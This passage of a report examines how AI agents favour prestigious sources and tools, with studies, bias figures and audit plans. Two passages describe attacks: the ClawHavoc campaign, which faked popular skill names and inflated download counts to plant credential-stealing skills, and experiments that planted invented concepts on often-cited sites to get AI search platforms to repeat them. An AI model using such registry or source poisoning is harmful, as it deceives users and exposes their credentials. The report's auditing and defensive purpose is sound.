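Khan and colleagues then replaced the names with credentials. All the models favoured venues with a higher h5-index, which is the largest number h such that h of a venue's papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. The models were much less consistent about social media follower counts, which are closer to popularity in the everyday sense. Some preferred news outlets with more followers and others preferred those with fewer. GPT-4.1-Mini favoured fewer followers when the researchers asked it to compare sources directly, but seemed to give more weight to higher counts when it chose between articles. An auditor should therefore test a model's choices instead of asking it what it prefers.

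The researchers also used real news stories about 3,855 events, each with one article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Hiding or swapping the outlets' names changed which articles most models chose. When articles from right-leaning outlets carried the names of left-leaning or centrist ones, the models still chose those articles. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

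Exposure during training is one possible cause, so Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The models ranked Fox News low and CNN and the BBC high, even though Fox News appeared with the phrase more often. The count covers only one phrase, but it doesn't support the idea that models simply prefer the names they have seen most.

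### Highly cited papers

Scholarly search offers a more direct test of popularity, because every paper has a citation count. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined references that ten models produced for academic writing in four fields. The references to real papers had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in those fields had 50 to 100.

People's reference lists would also have such a gap, so it isn't strong evidence of popularity bias by itself. Suppose one paper has 900 citations and nine others have 10 each. The median paper has 10 citations, but 91% of all citations go to the paper with 900. A fair test would compare the models' references with those people chose for the same subject.

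Other studies use human choices as the baseline, and their results are mixed. According to a summary in *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026), Algaba and colleagues found in 2025 that models amplify people's tendency to cite highly cited papers and prestigious venues. But in *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (2024), Tian, Liu and Bu asked models for 50 important papers in each of four fields of AI, compared the answers with a list of important papers, and found no extra preference for highly cited ones. The abstract of a later paper from the same group, *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports a preference for highly cited work, but the results section says that the papers the models recommended had fewer citations on average than the benchmark papers.

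The design of these two studies makes either conclusion doubtful. The researchers chose the benchmark partly by citation count, which would make almost any other list look less cited. They also counted recommended papers with fewer than 100 citations as errors, which removes evidence that a model recommends obscure work.

### Changing only the signs of authority

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) compared each model with itself, so they didn't need a separate baseline. In their September 2026 experiment, eight models answered 250 computer science questions by recommending one of ten papers. The titles and abstracts stayed the same, but the papers' authority details, such as venue, citation count and author h-indices, changed. In one version, high-tier and low-tier papers swapped these details. In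 another, mid-tier papers received inflated ones. Each model saw every version under three different instructions.

The swap changed 39.2% of the recommendations. The table shows which papers the models recommended, grouped by the papers' real standing.

| Real tier | Share of candidates | Recommended with real details | Recommended after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
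| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Emerging (2024–2026) | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

Adjusted for tier size, the models recommended a top-tier paper 2.9 times as often as a low-tier one when the authority details were real, and 1.1 times as often after the swap. The ratio would have stayed at 2.9 if only the title and abstract mattered, and reversed to about 0.3 if only the authority details did. The actual ratio after the swap is near the middle, so the text and the details seem to have mattered about equally. This estimate is rough because the tiers differed in size and the swap can't have been perfectly even.

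The shares are better evidence than the 39.2%. Each model answered each version once, with its default random sampling, so some recommendations would have changed even if the list had stayed the same. The version with inflated details suggests that this happened often. In that version, 21.7% of recommendations changed, but the mid-tier papers' share rose by only 2 points, from 20.8% to 22.8%. The papers with inflated details received 27.1% of recommendations, compared with the 25.6% expected from random choice. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended them slightly less often than chance. An auditor repeating this experiment should run the unchanged list twice to measure how many recommendations change at random.

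In a pilot with three small models, all ten papers had the same title and abstract, so only the authority details could affect the choice. Venue had the most weight, at 35% of the total, followed by the authors' median h-index (29%) and highest h-index (19%). The paper's own citation count, the detail closest to popularity, had 14%, and affiliation had 3%. Together, these details explained only a small part of the models' choices.

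### Prompts against the bias

Jinadu and colleagues tried two prompts to reduce the effect. With a neutral instruction, swapping the details changed 44.2% of recommendations. This fell to 41.9% with a mild prompt to disregard author fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts, and to 31.4% with a stronger prompt to ignore all signs of prestige and judge only the abstract.

The mild prompt raised the figure by 2.4 to 4.8 points in each of the three leading commercial models. The increases were significant only when combined. The overall result may have been weak because the mild prompt didn't mention venue, the strongest signal. The stronger prompt mentioned venue but was also more emphatic, so it's unclear which change helped.

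The prompts changed the models' explanations more than their recommendations. The share of explanations that mentioned authority fell 24 points, from 31.6% with the neutral instruction to 7.6% with the strong one, while the share of changed recommendations fell by only about 13 points. An auditor who read only the explanations would overestimate how well the prompt had worked.

Prompts may work better when they tell the model what to base its choice on. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Nano to choose between sellers on Amazon, it picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when they told it to focus on price. But that task is easier because most Amazon sellers have no reputation for the model to ignore.

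### Concentration without any names

Models may keep choosing the same few papers even without any prestige signals. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models random sets of 30 papers from a collection of 120 on one subject. The titles and abstracts were real, but the authors were invented, the years were random, and the venues and citation counts were hidden. Each model wrote a short text that could cite up to ten of the papers.

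The most cited tenth of the papers received 23.3% to 30.2% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the model had chosen at random. Models from different companies favoured largely the same papers. Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their combined choices were no more concentrated than random choices would be. One person did most of the experts' work, so this result is weak evidence of how experts in general would choose.

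Citations can be concentrated even when an agent sees no source names. The cause may be a shared judgement about what a citable paper looks like. A model might also recognise a paper from its title and abstract and recall its reputation. Hiding source names is therefore a weaker test than swapping them when the items themselves are famous.

### Preferred sources are not always popular ones

These experiments all show that source names and other signs of standing can affect a model's choice, but they give much weaker evidence that models prefer popular sources. The table shows the range of preference scores Song and colleagues found across the 12 models for some well-known sites and one specialist site.

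| Site | Kind of search | Preference score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Shopping | +11 to +25 |
| YouTube | Shopping | −35 to −12 |
| Booking.com | Accommodation | +6 to +21 |
| Expedia | Accommodation | −21 to −3 |
| Facebook | Accommodation | −52 to −19 |
| ACL Anthology | Research papers | +16 to +47 |
| YouTube | Research papers | −34 to −10 |

Every model preferred the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, to YouTube, which has far more visitors. This could be because the two sites offer different kinds of pages, but Expedia's low scores are harder to explain that way. Expedia is a booking site like Booking.com, yet all 12 models scored it below the average site in the accommodation searches, six of them significantly so, although most of the sites in those searches are much less well known.

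Reputation fits these results better than popularity does. The models tended to prefer sites whose results met more requirements on average, and they gave more weight to a paper's venue than to its citation count. In the brand experiment by Monaco and colleagues, real names ranked above invented ones, but better-known real names had no clear advantage over lesser-known ones. But popularity and reputation are often correlated, and none of these experiments varied them independently for real sources.

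Popularity can also influence an agent that has no preference for particular source names. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented sources to study how models respond when documents contradict each other. The models preferred some types of source to others, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. An agent might likewise accept a claim because many sites have copied it, whether or not it favors any of those sites.

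### Separating popularity from reputation

An auditor can separate these causes by varying them one at a time. In the trekking example, the auditor could write one policy page and show it under the names of four groups of insurers. The groups combine high or low popularity, measured by searches for the name, with a good or poor record on customer complaints. Each group needs several insurers, because any single name brings its own associations. The agent then chooses between this page and a fixed rival, with the order reversed in half the trials. The results might look like this:

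| | Good complaints record | Poor complaints record |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known insurer | 62% | 41% |
| Little-known insurer | 58% | 39% |

The effect of popularity is the average difference between the rows, (4 + 2)/2 = 3 percentage points. The effect of reputation is the average difference between the columns, (21 + 19)/2 = 20 points. In this made-up case, the agent responds mainly to reputation, even though it chooses the most popular insurers with good records most often.

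The auditor should then run the test twice, once with a page that leaves out the altitude limit and once with a page that states it. If the name affects the choice only when the limit is missing, the agent was using the name to fill a gap, and the remedy is to give it more complete pages. If the name still has an effect when the limit is stated, the last step is to make the little-known insurer's policy the better one and see whether the agent still passes it over.

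## Testing which tools an agent prefers

Agents choose tools as well as sources. Many tools now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, such as "send an email" or "compare insurance quotes". Agents can also load skills, which are folders of instructions for a particular task, sometimes with scripts.

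An agent usually chooses a tool in two stages. A registry or retriever first narrows thousands of tools to a shortlist. The language model then reads each tool's name, description and parameters (the inputs it accepts) and calls one. The model has no access to the tools' code.

The length of the shortlist affects how often the agent picks the right tool from it. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time when the length varied with the request, compared with 87.1% when the list always held five tools.

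Popularity can enter at four points:

1. **Training.** The model may have read about a well-known tool many times.
2. **Registry ranking.** *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) models the ranking on ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent, as word match + embedding match + 0.08 log(1 + downloads). If the logarithm is natural, having 3.5 times as many downloads makes up for a relevance score that is 0.1 lower.
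3. **Displayed counts.** As Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, note, ClawHub shows download counts and the marketplace skillsmp shows stars.
4. **List order.** If a registry sorts by downloads and the model tends to take the first tool, popular tools win even when the model never sees a count.

### The BiasBusters test

In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of five interchangeable tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for software services. One group forecast the weather, for example, and another identified the language of a text. Each group had 100 requests that any of its five tools could handle. The models received every request five times, once for each rotation of the tool list.

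The bias measure compares each tool's share of the choices, Pᵢ, with an equal share among K tools:

bias = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

If one of five tools gets 60% of the choices and the others get 10% each, the bias is ½ (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to move to make the shares equal. The maximum for five tools is 0.8. Blankenstein and colleagues used the same formula for positions in the list, then averaged the two results.

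| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

With 500 choices per group, random choice would score only about 0.04 on each measure. Averaging the two measures also makes the bias look smaller than it is, since a model that always took the first tool would score 0.8 for position and 0 for tool, an average of 0.4. Shuffling the list spreads the benefit of position evenly among the tools but doesn't remove a preference for a particular tool. Five of the seven models mostly favoured the same tools.

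To find the cause, Blankenstein and colleagues compared each tool's share with seven features, none of them a popularity count. The best predictor was the similarity between the request and the tool's description, but all seven features together explained less than 40% of the variation. Older tools had slightly smaller shares, though with so few tools this could be chance. A simple exposure effect would give older tools larger shares, since they have had more time to appear in training data.

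Scrambling all the tool descriptions and parameter explanations moved an average of 45% of Gemini's choices to other tools. Scrambling only the favourite tool's description moved 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least chosen tools moved 34%. The effect of a swap ranged from reversing the two tools' shares in one group to hardly changing them in another. Changing names alone had smaller and less consistent effects.

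The researchers also tested exposure during training by further training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text that kept mentioning one language-identification tool. The tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and ended at 12.8%, still below the 20% that an equal split would give. The text also explained what the tool did and which inputs it took, so the model may have learned when to use the tool instead of just becoming familiar with its name. Training on text that repeats the name without describing the tool would separate these two explanations.

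### Wording and order in newer models

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on equivalent tools that differed in only one field. The parameters had the largest effect. When the researchers renamed an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id", the models chose that tool over the unchanged one in 1% to 10% of trials, compared with 35% to 51% when the new name was "receiver".

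A tool's position in the list often determined whether the models chose it, while its name rarely mattered. When two tools for placing orders differed only in the name of the tool or its server, all five models chose the one listed first at least 92% of the time.

Wording can also lead models to pass over a better tool. In one test, the request was to email one person and copy a second, and only one of the two tools had a field for the copy. All five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second. But when it also had the "recipient_id" field, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials.

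In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) took groups of five real, functionally equivalent MCP servers and replaced the tools' names with random identifiers. They rewrote the descriptions for one server in each group to be accurate and complete. GPT-4o-mini chose that server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The test used only one older model, but it shows that a tool doesn't need a recognisable name to be chosen for most requests.

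### Filtering, then choosing at random

To reduce bias, Blankenstein and colleagues propose that a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, first pick out the tools that can handle the request, and that the system then choose one of them at random. With GPT-4.1 mini, this cut tool bias from 0.34 to 0.11 and position bias from 0.42 to 0.08.

In a separate test with eight candidates per request, 99.6% of the tools the filter kept were suitable, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones. When only two tools were suitable, it missed 23%. If the filter keeps missing the same tools, the bias remains.

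Random choice is fair only if the tools are equally good. If one of two tools fails on 1% of requests and the other on 21%, choosing at random fails on 11%. Price, speed and safety can differ just as much. Two skills that convert the same file aren't interchangeable if one can also read the user's passwords. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skill listings and found evidence that half could run shell commands and 13% could access credentials.

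Random choice also rewards duplicate listings. If one developer lists eight copies of a tool and two rivals list one each, the first developer gets 80% of the requests. It's safer to remove tools that don't meet the user's requirements, merge duplicates, and rank the rest by measured success, price and the access they need. The system can then choose at random among tools that tie.

### Choosing from very large pools

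*SkillSeek* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing skills from a curated pool of 192 and a marketplace pool of 34,000. An agent attempted 89 tasks, each with automatic checks. The table shows the average share of checks the agent passed using Qwen3.5-397B, the stronger of two language models.

| How the system chose skills | 192 skills | 34,000 skills |
|---|---|---|
| No skills available | 35.2% | 35.2% |
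| Keyword search (BM25) | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Embedding search with the BGE reranker | 48.0% | 40.9% |
| Embedding search with a small Qwen3 reranker | 43.0% | 44.2% |
| An agent that searches and rewrites skills | 39.7% | 44.2% |

The agent attempted each task only once per setting, so differences of a few points mean little. The costs differed more clearly. On the large pool, running all the tasks cost $51.30 with the searching agent, $27.54 with embedding search and the BGE reranker, and $27.41 without skills.

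Offering an agent more skills can make its results worse. Yang and colleagues cite earlier results in which one relevant skill raised the pass rate by 17.8 percentage points and two or three raised it by 18.6, but four or more raised it by only 5.9. When they loaded all 192 skills at once, the agent did no better than with none, and token costs rose by 59%.

All the search methods in the table select skills by their text, without stars or download counts, so a registry can find useful skills in a pool this large without using popularity. However, this pool had already been filtered for quality, and popularity might help more in an unfiltered registry.

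### How concentrated tool use is

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers and used npm and PyPI, the standard package registries for JavaScript and Python, to find monthly download figures for 3,854 of the servers.

| Registry | Top 1% of servers | Top 10% of servers |
|---|---|---|
| npm | 79.3% of downloads | 93.1% of downloads |
| PyPI | 42.9% of downloads | 74.5% of downloads |

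These figures count installations, which are a poor measure of how often agents call a tool. A coding agent that starts on a new virtual machine every day may download the same server each time and never call it. A chatbot connected to a remotely hosted server can call it thousands of times without downloading it. The figures also leave out private copies and cached installations. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

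Even an accurate count of installations would be weak evidence of a model's preferences, because in many cases a person chose the server. Companies' official servers received 58% of the downloads but offered only 5% of the tools. Developers may pick them because they are well known, or because the company that runs a service is likely to maintain the best connection to it.

Skill downloads are also concentrated, though less so. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June 2026. The top 10% had 46.9% of the downloads, and the Gini coefficient was 0.53. Stars and comments were much rarer. 77.9% of skills had neither, so for most skills a missing star is not evidence of poor quality.

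### Stars, download counts and manipulation

Experiments that change only a tool's stars or download count are hard to find. Neither Blankenstein and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested these. The evidence that popularity affects tool choice is therefore weaker than the evidence that wording or position does. The closest evidence comes from the tests on sources, where follower counts had inconsistent effects and inflated authority details had almost none.

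However, attackers have inflated counts in one documented case. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a campaign called ClawHavoc placed at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub in early 2026. They came from twelve accounts, one of which published 677. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated download counts and ratings so that their versions appeared above the real ones. Once installed, the skills stole passwords and other credentials.

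ClawHavoc shows that attackers can manipulate a registry's popularity signals. It doesn't show that a high download count itself makes a language model more likely to choose a skill, because the counts worked by moving skills up the list, and the copied names may also have helped. A registry that ranks by downloads should at least discount repeated downloads from the same source and sudden jumps from new accounts.

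### A test plan for tools

An auditor can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time:

1. **Build groups of equivalent tools.** Use at least three per group, because the models that Li and colleagues tested often took the first of two tools, which can hide other preferences. If possible, connect all the tools in a group to the same underlying service, so that quality, price and speed are identical.
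2. **Shuffle the order.** Run each request with every rotation of the list, then calculate tool bias and position bias.
3. **Mask the names.** Replace tool and server names with neutral labels and leave the rest unchanged. If the favourite's share falls towards an equal split, its name was helping. If it doesn't, compare the descriptions and parameters.
4. **Alter the counts.** Give all the tools the same description and parameters, then show one with 120,000 downloads and the others with 800. Move the high count from tool to tool and compare each tool's share with and without it. Do the same separately for stars. With 400 trials in each condition, the margin of error on a difference is at most about 7 percentage points.
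5. **Make a less popular tool better.** As in the source test, this is the last step. Add a requirement that only a tool with a low count can meet, such as the copy field in the email test, and see whether the agent switches to that tool.

The auditor should separately test the shortlist of tools the model sees, by running the registry's search with and without the download term in its ranking. For requests with a known best tool, the auditor should compare how often that tool makes the shortlist in each case.

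## Testing whether popular sources make answers wrong

A shopping agent harms the user whenever it picks the worse product. In the source-name tests, agents did this in 68% of choices between a worse item from a preferred site and a better one from an avoided site. A system that reads ten documents before answering can tolerate more bad selections, because a hub or a famous site can take several of the ten places without changing the answer, as long as a document with the right fact stays on the list and the model uses it.

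### A different list with the same evidence

Compressing an embedding model can change much of a results list while removing few relevant documents. In *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders*, Han (2026) stored the weights of five embedding models with fewer bits and compared search results before and after on three test collections. At four bits per weight, compression replaced 13% to 22% of the top ten results, depending on the model. The tenth-ranked document dropped out for about half the queries. Yet each model's average score for ranking quality changed by less than two points out of 100, and 97.8% of the dropped documents weren't relevant to the query.

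Most documents in any top ten are irrelevant, so that last figure should be compared with a baseline. At two bits per weight, Qwen3-Embedding lost nearly all of its top ten, and 10.6% of the lost documents were relevant, so roughly that share of its original lists was relevant. At four bits, only 2.1% of the lost documents were relevant. Relevant documents were therefore about a fifth as likely to drop out as they would have been by chance, presumably because many of them score well above the cutoff.

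An auditor should therefore count how many relevant documents remain rather than how many results have changed. But compression is only partly comparable to hubs, because it slightly disturbs the whole ranking, while a hub takes a place in many result lists and may repeatedly displace the same kind of passage.

A system's answers may improve less than its retrieval of evidence. On MuSiQue, for example, CatRAG's lead over HippoRAG 2 in answer score was less than half its lead in finding all the evidence. The model may already be able to answer from its training, or it may answer incorrectly even with the right passage.

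### The replacement test

To find out whether a hub or a popular source causes wrong answers, the auditor can replace it and see what happens:

1. Choose questions with known answers whose normal results include the hub or popular source.
2. Have the system answer each question from the normal results.
3. Replace the hub or popular source with an equally relevant document that is less popular. Keep the position and the approximate length the same, and have the system answer again.
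4. Count the questions that go from wrong to right (b) and from right to wrong (c).

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the questions that changed:

statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose 40 of 500 questions go from wrong to right and 15 go from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 25/500, or 5 percentage points. The statistic is 625/55, or about 11.4, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the replacement made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand tests. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 8 points.

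Any change to the documents can change an answer, so the test needs a control. The auditor goes back to the normal results, replaces a randomly chosen document instead of the popular one, and follows the same rules for relevance, length and position. If 24 questions then go from wrong to right and 19 from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 1 point. About 4 of the original 5 points would then be specific to the popular document. The auditor can check whether that difference could be chance by comparing the two edited versions directly with McNemar's test.

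The choice of replacement also determines what the test measures. If the hub is a cookie notice, an equally relevant replacement is just as useless, so the test can only show whether the notice confused the model. To measure the harm from displacement, the auditor should insert the best passage that the hub pushed off the list. Both versions are worth running, because a misleading document needs a different repair from one that only takes up space.

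The result applies only to questions that retrieve the hub. If one in ten user questions does, a 5-point gain on those questions is a half-point gain overall.

There is little direct evidence of this kind for natural hubs. Madhu and colleagues argue that their fourfold reduction in skewness helps explain their system's better retrieval, but they compared whole models and didn't swap individual hubs. *With Argus Eyes* added background text about entities that retrievers tend to miss, which raised a score for the quality of the top ten results by an average of 4.5 points. That score measures search quality, and answers might improve less or not at all. Planted hubs did make answers worse in the attacks on text indexes, but they filled most of the top ten results, which natural hubs rarely do.

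### Passages that outrank the answer

A passage without the answer can outrank one that contains it for reasons unrelated to its source. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sets of 250 questions about facts from Wikipedia, using pairs of documents that differed in one feature at a time. The retrievers favoured short documents, documents with the answer near the start, and documents that spelled a name exactly as the question did. They also had a weaker preference for documents that repeated the name.

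The researchers then combined several of these features. One question was who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One document gave the game's title twice, followed by a sentence about its reviews. The other included a sentence naming Ubisoft as the publisher, in the middle of a passage about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, the eight retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher only 0.4% to 8.0% of the time.

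Fayyaz and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini one document per question. With the document that contained the answer, GPT-4o was right 93.6% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 88.0%. With the document that retrievers preferred, accuracy fell to about the same level as with no document. In a third test, they added a sentence with a wrong answer to the preferred document. Retrievers ranked this altered document above the one that contained the answer every time, and it made the answers worse than no document did, by 34% according to the paper's abstract.

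This experiment tests a worst case, since few real documents put a fact about a video game inside a description of a town. The language model also received only one document, whereas a normal system might have given it both. The experiment shows what happens when the evidence is missing, but not how often a retriever's preferences keep the evidence out of the top ten results.

An overview from a famous site may outrank a small insurer's policy because of its format rather than its popularity. The overview is often short and names its subject in the title and first line, while the policy may run to forty pages, with the altitude limit near the end. To check, the auditor can cut both to the same length, put the key sentence in the same place and search again. If the order reverses, the fix is to split long documents into better chunks.

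### Famous subjects and the value of retrieval

How much a bad list can hurt also depends on what the model knows without it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities ranging from obscure to famous, as measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, larger models did little better than smaller ones. A model with 6 billion parameters got about 15% right, and the strongest version of GPT-3 got 19% right.

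Retrieval helped so much on those questions that a model with only 2.7 billion parameters and a search tool beat GPT-3 without one. On popular entities, though, retrieval could make large models worse, because a misleading passage could lead them to get questions wrong that they would otherwise have answered correctly. So Mallen and colleagues had the system search only when the entity's popularity was below a threshold, which improved results by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. Their system passed only the top passage to the model, so if that passage was bad, the model had no useful retrieved evidence.

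*RPDR* repeated the comparison in 2026 with several retrievers. The table shows the share of PopQA questions that GPT-3.5, by then an old model, answered correctly.

| Source of information | Rare entities | Less common entities | Common entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memory only | 22.7% | 36.4% | 50.3% |
| BM25 keyword search | 30.5% | 31.8% | 42.6% |
| Contriever, a dense retriever | 29.7% | 41.5% | 52.7% |
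| *RPDR*'s own dense retriever | 41.4% | 42.9% | 52.1% |

On questions about common entities, BM25 lowered accuracy by 7.7 points, while Contriever raised it by 2.4 points. This is probably because BM25 put an answer in the top ten results for only 53.8% of these questions, compared with 80.0% for Contriever. The harm therefore seems to come from result lists that lack the answer, and a better retriever can prevent it even for famous subjects.

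Better retrieval also made little difference to accuracy on questions about rare entities. BM25 put an answer in the top ten results for 62.6% of these questions and Contriever for 52.3%, but GPT-3.5's accuracy with the two retrievers differed by less than a percentage point.

Newer models can still lose accuracy when they search. Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026), in *Think Before You Link*, tested models on a related task, which was to read a text in one of five languages, look at an accompanying image and identify the Wikipedia entry for a marked name or phrase. They compared two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model:

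| Version of the model | No search | Keyword search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 83.5% | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 84.2% | 85.8% | 87.9% |

Search made the version without reasoning more accurate on rare entities but less accurate overall. Both kinds of search improved the overall accuracy of the version with reasoning. Pengpun and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model make better use of what it retrieves. Size matters too, because search lowered the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model even with reasoning. An auditor should therefore run the replacement test on the model that will answer users' questions, since a smaller or older one may be easier to mislead.

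They also found that ranking entities by page views misses many difficult ones. They ranked entities by 15 measures, including page views, the number of Wikipedia language editions and the number of facts in Wikidata. On average, the bottom 5% on one measure shared only 37% of its entities with the bottom 5% on another. The previous best system lost about 37 percentage points of accuracy both on entities with few page views and on entities with few recorded facts. Grouping test questions by page views alone would hide many of the entities with few recorded facts.

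Some systems now decide when to search without using popularity. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) instead uses the model's uncertainty, measured between reasoning steps. High uncertainty about an entity was a good sign of missing knowledge, particularly for entities that appeared in fewer than 100 documents.

### A theory of crowding

Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, offer a mathematical account of how popular subjects could crowd out rare ones. Here a popular subject is one with many documents. Suppose a query has one correct document, and on average n other documents lie closer to the query than that document does. If the other documents are scattered at random, the chance that none of them is closer, so that the correct document ranks first, is

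P(success) = e^(−n)

The chance of success is 37% when n is 1 and 5% when n is 3. Doubling the number of documents on the popular subject doubles n, so the chance of success falls quickly.

A system that passes a shortlist of L documents to a reranker can tolerate more competition. If each document on the popular subject has a probability I of being closer than the correct one, the shortlist fills up at about

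N = L / I

With a shortlist of 100 and a probability of 1 in 1,000, the limit is 100,000 documents. At 50,000, about 50 competitors are closer than the correct document, so it almost always makes the shortlist. At 150,000, about 150 are closer, so it almost never does. Ashrafi and Roth call this change a phase transition. The arithmetic is correct, but the result follows almost directly from the assumption that the documents are scattered independently.

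Their tests on real data support a decline more clearly than a sudden collapse. Among questions from Quora, the search matched nearly every question with its duplicate when there were few competitors. With about 200,000 competitors, it still ranked the duplicate first for a little under 60% of questions. In a test with newsgroup posts, success fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. However, the researchers defined the correct post as the one on the same topic whose embedding was closest to the query. This definition guarantees near-perfect results at the start, and a competing post might have been just as relevant. All the tests used small embedding models and measured retrieval.

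The second half of the theory predicts that a system that learns from its users will gradually lose rare subjects altogether. In a simulation, 98% of queries concerned crime films and the rest film noir. Searches for film noir worked well for about 1,500 steps, then success dropped below 10% within another 500. But the simulated learning only pulled documents towards the queries they resembled, whereas retrievers usually also learn from passages that don't match a query, which pushes different subjects apart.

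The two halves also rest on opposite assumptions about documents near a query. In the first, e^(−n) is the probability of success, so more nearby documents make the search worse. In the second, it is the loss that learning is meant to reduce, so more nearby documents make the search better. Either assumption could suit some systems, but because the two conflict, the first half's results can't support the second.

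The static half is still useful as a warning about growing indexes. An engineer who plans to add 50,000 general travel articles can first add them to a copy of the index and check whether questions about altitude limits still retrieve the right clause. Ashrafi and Roth suggest filtering by subject before the embedding search, which would exclude the general articles from that search, but they haven't tested it.

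### Getting an invented concept cited

On the open web, where a document appears can affect whether it reaches an answer. Liu and colleagues mapped which sites ten AI search platforms cite most, then invented a concept and published articles about it on sites from that map. Within seven days, eight of the ten platforms had cited the articles. In a follow-up with ten more invented topics, nine got a citation or had a made-up detail appear in an answer.

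To test how the choice of site affects answers, Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-discussed places. They put one article from each pair on an often-cited site and the other on a site that the platforms rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 articles before one had any visible effect, and 40 articles on a self-hosted website had no visible effect within a week.

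This is strong evidence that the choice of site matters, but it doesn't isolate any bias in the language model. A platform may crawl often-cited sites more frequently and so index their new pages sooner. Often-cited sites also aren't necessarily the ones people visit most.

Answers that cited an article didn't always repeat its claims. Across the seven days and three main topics, 17.5% of answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a detail the researchers had planted in the articles. Existing coverage of a topic also seemed to reduce the articles' influence. Once a platform had cited an article about the invented concept, 62.9% of its later answers on the subject did too, and 32.2% repeated a planted detail. For an opinion on a widely discussed subject, the figures were 18.8% and 3.5%. The topics differed in other ways, so prior coverage may not explain the whole gap.

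Because the concept was invented, the experiments had no true account of it to set against the false one. They therefore show that false material can enter answers through often-cited sites, but not that agents choose it over better evidence. To test that, an auditor could put a true account and a false one in a private copy of an index, label one with an often-cited site and the other with an obscure site, then swap the labels. If answers are wrong more often when the false account has the often-cited label, that label is contributing to the errors.

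### When popular sources help

The replacement test can also show that the popular source improves accuracy. If replacing it changes 15 answers from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, accuracy falls by 5 points, so using the popular source was the right choice.

Popularity is most likely to help when two pages disagree and nothing in either one settles the matter. Suppose graded samples show that pages from well-known sites are right 92% of the time and pages from little-known sites 85%. If the sites make mistakes independently and exactly one of two conflicting pages is right, the probability that it's the well-known one is

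(0.92 × 0.15) / (0.92 × 0.15 + 0.08 × 0.85) = 0.67

Even if a well-known site is only modestly more accurate than a little-known one, it is right in two out of three of their disagreements. This advantage disappears if the little-known site is the specialist. For example, the small insurer that wrote a policy is a better source on that policy's altitude limits than a famous comparison site that summarised it.

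The advantage also depends on where the popularity comes from. A large platform where anyone can publish may have as many visitors as an edited site, but most of those visitors will never see a new article on an obscure subject, let alone correct it. The auditor should therefore measure accuracy separately for edited sites and open platforms, and for common and specialised questions, before letting a system break ties by popularity.

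## Auditing where an answer came from

The tests so far start from questions that the auditor chose. An overseer, such as an editor who has to approve an agent's report, starts from a finished answer and has to work backwards. That takes six records, each of which can reveal a different problem in the answer about trekking insurance:

| Record | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Queries the agent issued | The agent added a famous insurer's name to its first search |
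| Results the search returned | The small insurer's policy never appeared |
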